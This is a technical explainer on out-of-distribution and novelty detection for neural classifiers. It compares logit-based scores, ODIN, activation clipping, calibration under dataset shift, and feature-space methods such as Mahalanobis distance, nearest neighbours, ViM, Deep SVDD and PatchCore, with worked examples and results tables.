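The digit classifier that Rausch and colleagues tested used a novelty score computed from its own outputs. Such a score relies on a network that already exists for another purpose, so it needs no second model and usually no further training. The last layer of a classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Methods differ in how they reduce these numbers to a single score.

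### Four scores from the same outputs

Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits for K classes. Softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the highest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. Later work added scores that use the logits directly. With signs chosen so that a higher score means a more novel input, the four common ones are:

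- softmax score: 1 − max p_k
- entropy: −Σ p_k ln p_k
- maximum logit score: −max z_k
- energy: −ln Σ exp(z_k)

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits outputs the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The first row of the table gives the four scores for these logits, and the other rows give the scores for two variations.

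| Logits | Softmax score | Entropy | Maximum logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.064 | 0.274 | −4 | −4.066 |
| (1, −2, −3) | 0.064 | 0.274 | −1 | −1.066 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.505 | 0.739 | −4 | −4.702 |

In the second row, every logit is 3 lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the softmax score and the entropy don't change, while the other two scores rise by 3. In the third row, cat and dog both have a high logit. The softmax score and entropy are much higher because softmax splits the probability between the two classes, but the energy is the lowest in the table. An image that could equally well be a cat or a dog therefore looks novel by the first two scores but very familiar by energy.

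Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that softmax discards useful information. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest logit (here −4.066 + 4 = −0.066). Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so these differences partly cancel in the sum. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the datasets.

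Liu and colleagues also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it a direct measure of novelty. Ordinary training gives only weak support for this, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. Familiar images often do have lower energy in practice, but the loss does not require it.

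The maximum logit has a similar advantage when there are many classes. If an image fits several similar classes, such as breeds of dog, softmax divides the probability among them and the confidence drops, whereas the highest logit can stay the same. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the maximum logit beat earlier methods on all the large-scale tasks they tried, some with hundreds of classes.

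*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images tend to produce flatter logits. It proposes a newer score, LogitGap, which is the highest logit minus the average of the others. LogitGap is 3.5 for the first two rows of the table and 2 for the third. Like softmax, it therefore ignores the overall level of the logits, which Liu and colleagues consider informative.

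### Temperature and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the logits (4, 1, 0), T = 2 lowers the highest probability from 0.936 to 0.736, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.997. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used a very high temperature, up to 1,000, in a detector called ODIN. All the probabilities are then close to 1/K, but the small differences between them still matter. When T is large, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T, which makes the highest probability approximately

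1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(KT),

where z̄ is the mean of all the logits. Ranking images by this number is the same as ranking them by how far the highest logit is above the mean, so a high temperature produces almost the same ranking as LogitGap. At T = 1, in contrast, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give a confidence of nearly 1, and rounding can make such values identical. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends computing softmax with 64-bit numbers or a raised temperature for any task that depends on ranking.

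ODIN also changes the image slightly before scoring it. Let S be the highest probability at temperature T, and let g be the gradient of ln S, which gives the effect of each pixel on the confidence. ODIN replaces the image x with

x̃ = x + ε sign(g),

so that every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises confidence. For small ε, this adds about ε Σ |g_j| to ln S. The perturbation therefore helps if confidence is more sensitive to the pixels of familiar images than to those of novel ones, as Liang and colleagues found. It costs one pass backwards through the network and a second pass forwards.

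ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset. The gain was smaller for a Wide ResNet, whose FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% on the same task. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on whole TinyImageNet images shrunk to size, it still accepted 44.3% of the novel images with ODIN, compared with 82.2% without it.

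These results also depended on information that a deployed detector would lack. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested on the rest of that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless criticises the procedure for needing a different ε for each kind of novelty, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD images.

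### Clipping large activations

Some overconfidence comes from a few unusually large features, the numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the features of familiar and unfamiliar images in a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. Averaged over familiar images, the features were all about the same size, but averaged over unfamiliar images, some were much larger than the rest. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so one very large feature can be enough to give a class a high logit.

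ReAct replaces each feature h_j with min(h_j, c), where c is a fixed ceiling, and then computes the logits and score as usual. Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. A familiar image with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8) has a logit of 3.4, and a novel one with features (4.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a logit of 4.3. With a ceiling of 1, the familiar image's logit stays at 3.4 and the novel image's logit drops to 1.3.

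Sun and colleagues set the ceiling so that 90% of the features on familiar data fell below it, a percentage they chose using images of random noise. On ImageNet, with energy as the score, clipping lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. It also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by classifying with the original features. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. Too low a ceiling also removes useful information. When the ceiling cut off the top 35% of familiar features, FPR95 on ImageNet rose to 74.6%, worse than without clipping.

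### Growing confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a classifier with ReLU units becomes increasingly confident along almost any straight path away from the data. This happens because the classifier, like a ReLU autoencoder, becomes linear far from the data.

Take a point x and move outwards along the ray αx by increasing α. Once the ray has entered its last linear region, the logit of class k is

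z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where the vector v_k and the number a_k no longer change. The difference between two logits is then

z_k − z_l = α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l).

This difference grows in proportion to distance unless (v_k − v_l) · x is zero. The class whose logit rises fastest therefore leads the others by a growing margin, and its probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues assume only that no two classes have the same v in any region, and they consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

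Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.1 times the distance d. The confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.1d)).

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Temperature scaling only delays this growth in confidence. With T = 2, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 200 instead of 100. The maximum logit and energy also fail if at least one logit rises along the ray, because inputs farther out then score as more familiar. They would flag these inputs only if every logit fell. Clipping the features, as ReAct does, stops the growth, but the confidence may already be high when it levels off.

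Other kinds of classifier avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues wrote that obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

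The theorem concerns inputs that can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values have limits. If each of 784 pixels lies between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 28 apart, and a gap between class scores that grows by 0.1 per unit of distance would give at most 94% confidence. The theorem therefore cannot by itself explain overconfidence on ordinary photographs. It applies more directly to measurements with no natural limit, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

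For images, Hein and colleagues instead changed the training by adding noise images and penalising any confident prediction on them. The resulting networks could still make confident predictions on slightly altered noise, so in a second version the researchers searched near each noise image for the most confident prediction and penalised that one. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, with a similar error rate on the original task. Another remedy is to use a Bayesian approximation, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights.

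### Calibration after a shift

The more common use of temperature is calibration, for which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and often the most effective method. A developer sets aside some labelled data from the training distribution and picks the single T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. The usual measure of success is expected calibration error (ECE), which is found by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images from 4.16% to 1.14%.

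The fitted T corrects the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on that data, but a shift in the data can change the mismatch. Suppose a model is 90% confident on average but right only 80% of the time, and T lowers its confidence to 80%. If blurry images later reduce its accuracy to 50% but its rescaled confidence only to 70%, the model is overconfident again, this time by 20 points, and this can't be measured directly without labels for those images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts, and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse.

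*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the effect on large pretrained models for satellite images. With T fitted on clear images, temperature scaling changed one model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 on images with moderately heavy artificial cloud. With heavier cloud, temperature scaling increased the calibration error, although the likelihood of the correct labels still improved.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, shows that the correction can do harm. Its two models were underconfident on the dataset used for fitting, so the best temperatures were below 1 (0.75 to 0.82) and raised their confidence. On X-rays from a different dataset, the same temperatures didn't consistently improve ECE and made the models more confident in their wrong predictions, which a developer who looked only at ECE could miss.

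In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), temperature scaling and similar corrections helped with mild image corruptions, but under severe shift they sometimes left models worse calibrated than no correction. Fitting the correction on more varied data can partly remedy this. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration under shift improved when the calibration data included about one image of an unrelated class for every ten familiar images. The added images didn't have to resemble the familiar ones.

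Even successful calibration may do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, dividing the logits by T keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, and with more classes the order usually changes little at moderate temperatures. A system that refuses its least confident cases will therefore refuse nearly the same ones as before. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 but did not improve the choice of which predictions to accept.

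### Doubt between known labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that all these scores have a more basic flaw, because doubt about which known label fits is not the same as novelty. They tested ambiguous familiar images and novel images that share features with a known class.

Li and colleagues took ambiguous ImageNet photographs, which human annotators said show objects from more than one class, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the standard 1,000. The AUROC was only about 0.6, so the scores ranked the ambiguous familiar image as more novel than the novel one in roughly four out of ten pairs. They deliberately chose the hardest familiar images for this test, and the scores did better on ordinary ones.

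For the novel images, they trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10's cars from its trucks and then showed it dogs. The network classified many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its confidence values for dogs overlapped completely with those for real trucks. Telling cars from trucks doesn't require any feature that would set a dog apart. Large ImageNet classifiers had the same trouble with photographs of striped surfaces, which all their output scores detected as novel about as poorly as chance.

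A broader benchmark used three OOD datasets to test 14 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the softmax score and over 60% for each of the other three, so all four scores missed most of the novel images.

| Model | OOD data | Softmax score, FPR95 | Maximum logit score, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
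| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The ViT-G/14 DINOv2 is a very large model pretrained on images from the internet. It does better than the ResNet-50 throughout, but even with its better score, it misses 45% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. Neither score is always better, since the maximum logit is worse for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD but better in the other three rows.

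Li and colleagues ran a similar test on BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. The two OOD datasets were SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with passages from Wikipedia. The paper's text reports an FPR95 above 0.95 for SNLI and above 0.92 for QNLI, but its detailed results list 0.83 to 0.88 for QNLI. The SNLI result is no better than chance. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so it is a case of covariate shift. If the model still classifies the captions correctly, accepting them is right for many purposes, and failing to detect them matters less than failing to detect dogs among trucks.

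### Catching wrong answers

Doubt between labels is a sensible measure for catching mistakes on familiar kinds of input. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones by confidence was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The confidence values were misleading, since wrong predictions on MNIST had an average confidence of 86% and the digit classifier had 91% confidence on random noise. But a detector compares each score with a threshold, so only the order of the scores has to be right. Correct predictions on real digits usually had higher confidence than predictions on noise, and the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.90.

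Novel data were harder to detect when they were closer to the familiar data. With a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 for novel text from Twitter but only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

More complex methods have not consistently beaten this baseline at catching errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* tested common methods on a range of realistic causes of failure, including shifts, and none outperformed the softmax score on all of them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for errors on familiar kinds of medical image, and warned that a method's success at OOD detection or calibration does not reliably predict its success at catching these errors. Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues say the softmax score is still highly competitive for OOD detection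 too.

The softmax score, entropy, maximum logit and energy also take little computation. They need only a few operations on numbers the classifier already computes, whereas DUO needs a separate diffusion model. A developer can therefore use one of these scores as a first check even when a slower detector follows it.

A single confidence value leaves out most of what the network has computed. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that features can change in many directions that hardly affect the highest probability, so an image can have very unusual features and an ordinary confidence. Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class. It matched or improved on the softmax score at ranking likely errors in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift, and helped most on natural shifts such as unusual photographs of familiar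 objects.

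## Distance from the training data in feature space

A classifier's features contain more information than its outputs. For example, a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 reduces 512 features to 10 weighted sums, the logits, so the features can change by any amount in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered images heavily while changing their features only in such directions. The altered images looked like none of the familiar ones, but the classifier remained highly confident about them.

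Feature-based detectors may catch such images because they measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. This requires novel inputs to produce unusual features, which depends on what the network has learned.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest feature-based score is the plain (Euclidean) distance from an input's features to the average features of the nearest class. However, features vary more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary together around their class averages. For an input with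 feature vector h, the novelty score is

s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

Suppose a network has only two features, and one class has its average at (0, 0). Each feature has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Inverting Σ gives, for any point (a, b),

squared distance = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

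| Point | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The point (2, 2) is twice as far from the average as (1, −1), but it lies along the diagonal, where the training points have a standard deviation of 1.38. The standard deviation across the diagonal is only 0.32, so (1, −1) is much more unusual.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. The log density of h under class c is then −½(h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c) plus a constant. Multiplying this out gives one term, −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, that is the same for every class, and others that are linear in h or constant. Softmax depends only on differences between classes, so the common term cancels, leaving exactly the form that a classifier's last layer computes. The Mahalanobis score keeps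 the common term, which makes the density fall far from all the classes.

In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet with 34 layers on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD data.

| Novelty score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, with altered input | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
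| Mahalanobis, both additions | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The basic Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax score but was well behind ODIN. Most of the improvement came from two additions. The first changes the image slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers, since earlier layers often separated familiar from novel images better than the last one. Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on validation samples, but report that the method performed as well when tuned using only ID data.

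### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features within each class were not normally distributed. With thousands of images, a statistical test can reject normality because of small deviations, so this result does not by itself make the Mahalanobis score a bad one. But if a class contains two separate groups of images, such as close-ups of dogs' faces and photographs of whole dogs, the average of its features may fall in the empty space between them. The same problem affects autoencoder codes that form two clusters.

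Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It divides each feature vector by its length, giving a vector z, and finds the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training examples:

s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. Nearest-neighbour distance did not perform well when applied directly to an ordinary classifier's features, and they found it essential to divide each feature vector by its length.

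With the same ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two distances had quite different strengths.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis, FPR95 | Nearest neighbours, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| LSUN | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis score did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five datasets but failed severely on the other two. Nearest neighbours had a better average and a less severe worst result, which matters to a developer who does not know what novelties to expect.

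Both distances detect novel images better if training makes the features more compact. Sun and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. The average FPR95 fell to 11.1% for nearest neighbours, compared with 16.5% for SSD+, a Mahalanobis method trained the same way. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours still accepted 38.8% of the novel images and SSD+ accepted 45.5%.

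The nearest-neighbour method has to store features for the whole training set, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix. Approximate search keeps the delay to milliseconds, even with billions of images.

### Combining features with logits

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines energy with a score that applies the idea of PCA to features instead of pixels. Wang and colleagues find the directions in which the training features vary most and measure the length r of the part of a feature vector that lies outside them, which they call the residual. Like the reconstruction error of PCA, the residual does not depend on how far an input lies along the main directions. Nor does it depend on which class the input resembles, which is how Wang and colleagues explain its weaker results on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species where small differences between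 similar classes matter.

ViM adds this missing information from the logits z_k:

s(x) = αr − ln Σ exp(z_k).

The second part is the energy score. The constant α is the average highest logit on training data divided by the average residual, which puts the two parts on a similar scale. In the original formulation, αr is the logit of an extra "virtual" class and the score is that class's softmax probability, which ranks inputs in the same order.

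Suppose α = 5 and a familiar image has a residual of 2 and an energy of −10. Its ViM score is 10 − 10 = 0. A novel image that the classifier is very confident about has an energy of −12, so energy alone would rank it as more familiar. If its residual is 4, its ViM score is 20 − 12 = 8, which correctly ranks it as less familiar.

Using BiT, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.909 with ViM over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. Li and colleagues compared ViM with the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on several models and found no consistent advantage. Combining two scores can help only when one detects OOD inputs that the other misses. A simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some models on Textures but had no clear benefit on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

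### One-class networks that collapse

Most of these scores rely on a classifier, which needs labelled classes for its training. One-class methods need only normal examples, as autoencoders do, but they don't reconstruct anything. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network f to map every normal input close to a fixed point c. In its simpler version, it minimises

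(1/N) Σ ‖f(x_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²,

where the second sum runs over the weight matrices of the layers and keeps the weights small. The novelty score is ‖f(x) − c‖². An anomaly should land farther from c because the network has never learned to bring such inputs close.

But the training data contain no anomalies, so a network that maps every input to c would minimise the first term perfectly and give every input a novelty score of zero. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the simplest form of this collapse, in which all the weights are zero and the network outputs the same constant for every input. If c equals that constant, the whole loss is zero.

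Designers can prevent the easiest kinds of collapse. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), Ruff and colleagues found that training can reach a constant solution if c is trainable or if the layers have bias terms (constants added to their weighted sums). With a bias in the last layer, the network can ignore its input and output c. Ruff and colleagues also advise against bounded activations such as sigmoids. A sigmoid unit can settle near its maximum for every input and so act as a bias.

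These restrictions still don't reward the network for preserving differences between inputs. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty against collapse and adjusts its strength during training. *DASVDD* (2021) adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss, because a network cannot reconstruct different inputs from one constant code. This requires a weight to balance the two terms, and a poorly chosen weight can let one dominate. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing collapse a recurring question for deep one-class methods.

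### Memory banks for industrial inspection

PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced, avoids this kind of collapse by not training a network at all. It takes features from a network that others have already trained on ImageNet and stores the features of normal products in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a typical version, which works as follows:

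1. A WideResNet-50 with fixed weights computes 784 feature vectors for each image, one for each small patch. With 200 to 300 images of defect-free products, this gives about 200,000 vectors.
2. A selection step keeps a small subset of these vectors, called a coreset. It chooses them so that no discarded vector is too far from the nearest one it keeps. Keeping 1% would leave about 2,000.
3. For a new image, the detector measures each patch's average distance to its nine nearest vectors in the bank.
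4. The largest of the 784 distances becomes the image's novelty score. The distances also form a map that shows an inspector where the defect might be.

Taking the largest distance makes the score sensitive to small defects. If a scratch affects 3 of the 784 patches and raises their distances from 1 to 5, the average rises only from 1 to about 1.015, but the maximum rises to 5. But one harmless speck of dust may cause a false alarm. PatchCore also compares patches separately, so it may miss a product whose parts all look normal but are arranged incorrectly.

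The method suits factories, where normal products look so alike that a few hundred images can cover most of their variation. Its performance depends on that coverage. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* lets people correct the memory bank after deployment without retraining the network. It finds that the extent of undersampling in the bank predicts where these corrections help.

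The selection step takes much more computation for larger collections of images. It needs the distances between all pairs of patches, as *LUMIN* (2026) points out, and 200,000 patches form about 20 billion pairs. *LUMIN* proposes choosing representative images before compressing their patches. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) instead processes the patches in chunks and repeatedly merges the selected vectors, so it never holds the full set in memory. It also transforms the features to remove their correlations and give them equal variance, which makes the Euclidean distance between two transformed patches equal to the Mahalanobis distance between the originals.

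### Feature collapse in classifiers

A classifier has to tell its classes apart, so it can't map every input to the same point. But it can discard any difference its task doesn't require, so it can map very different inputs to nearly the same features. This is called feature collapse. For example, suppose two classes differ only in the first of two measurements. A network can classify them perfectly with a single feature that copies the first measurement. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) then have identical features, even if the second measurement was close to zero throughout training.

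Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a ResNet-18 trained only on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks using features that respond to animals, without learning to distinguish one furry animal from another.

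If the features lack the information needed to distinguish novel inputs from the training data, no distance formula can recover it. A nearest-neighbour search would find cats close to every dog, and the logits would be no more helpful because the network computes them from the same features.

### Training that preserves distance

One remedy is to train the classifier so that different inputs keep different features. For any two inputs x and x′, the aim is

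a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

Three well-known methods share this aim but score novelty differently. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification; van Amersfoort et al., 2020) learns a central point for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. Its training penalises the network for responding too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process; Liu et al., 2020) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty; Mukhoti et al., 2021) keeps the ordinary last layer and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features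 after training. It uses low density in feature space as a sign of novelty and high softmax entropy as a sign of ambiguity. All three need only one network, rather than the several in an ensemble.

SNGP and DDU control distances using residual blocks, which compute h(x) = x + g(x). A technique called spectral normalisation limits the layers' weights so that g changes by at most c times as much as its input. The triangle inequality then gives

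(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

If c is below 1, a block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. But the bounds multiply across blocks and quickly become loose. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs that start one unit apart could end up anywhere from 0.001 to 58 units apart. If c is 1 or more, the bounds do not rule out collapse.

The guarantee also covers only the residual blocks. A small colour image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and the ResNet-18 reduces them to 512 features. No continuous function can make that reduction for all possible images without mapping some different ones to the same point, so other parts of the network must lose information.

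Even perfect preservation of distance might not be very useful, because the pixel distance between images is a poor guide to novelty. Moving a photograph a few pixels to one side changes most of its pixel values but not its subject. A distance-preserving network might keep dogs separate from cats but place them no farther from cats than cats are from each other, so the detector would still need a way to identify which differences matter.

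### Missing and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues measured how much error comes from information missing from the features and how much from information that the detector fails to use. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and, for each OOD dataset, trained a linear "oracle" to separate ID features from OOD features. The oracle learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have, yet it still made mistakes on held-out images from the harder datasets. They call 1 minus its AUROC an irreducible error, since no detector using those features could remove it.

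That description is somewhat too strong, because a linear oracle can miss a difference that a more flexible one would find. Li and colleagues call it a proxy for the best possible performance. The oracle also uses only the last features, while Lee and colleagues had found that earlier layers often separate novel images better. The result is good evidence that the usual features lack useful information, but it doesn't set a strict limit for every detector with access to the network.

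Li and colleagues then tested whether the Mahalanobis score was using the wrong directions in feature space. They applied PCA to ID and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Restricting the score to these directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

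Irrelevant directions can greatly weaken the Mahalanobis score because they add variance to it. Suppose novel inputs differ from familiar ones by four standard deviations in one direction and not at all in 500 others. The score in that one direction has an AUROC above 0.99. With all 501 directions, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 501, with a standard deviation of about 32. Novelty adds only 16 to the average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

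The correction relied on OOD data to choose the directions and how many to use, and the choice did not transfer between OOD datasets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. Methods that try to find the useful directions from ID data alone, including ViM, had little or no advantage over the ordinary Mahalanobis score on the vision transformers.

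It is unclear whether a detector should correct for covariance. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet better than plain distance did. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they used a ResNet-50's features to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. They gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into plain distance. Detection improved at every step, although the Gaussian model described the familiar data less accurately each time.

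Larger models have richer features, but in Li and colleagues' tests of twelve models, performance on near-OOD inputs improved only slowly with size. The largest model, the ViT-G/14 DINOv2, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors did consistently worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features.

### Larger pretrained representations

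More recent evidence is more encouraging. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used features from large pretrained networks without changing their weights. Their Mahalanobis detector needs no class labels because it fits one mean and one covariance matrix to all the ID features. The table gives its AUROC on features from three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without labels.

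| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD test sets for it. Increasing model size helped most on these test sets and on CIFAR-100, where the novel images resemble the familiar ones. It did not help with house numbers, which the smallest model already detected almost perfectly. On SSB-hard, even the largest model ranked about one in seven pairs of novel and familiar images in the wrong order, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that some near-OOD error remains.

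Barkley and colleagues also tested a more complex detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how typical an input is of its local surroundings. On the two ImageNet-200 tasks, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one, so the choice of detector mattered little once the features were good enough. ReSCOPED also reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, close to earlier results from networks fine-tuned with labels.

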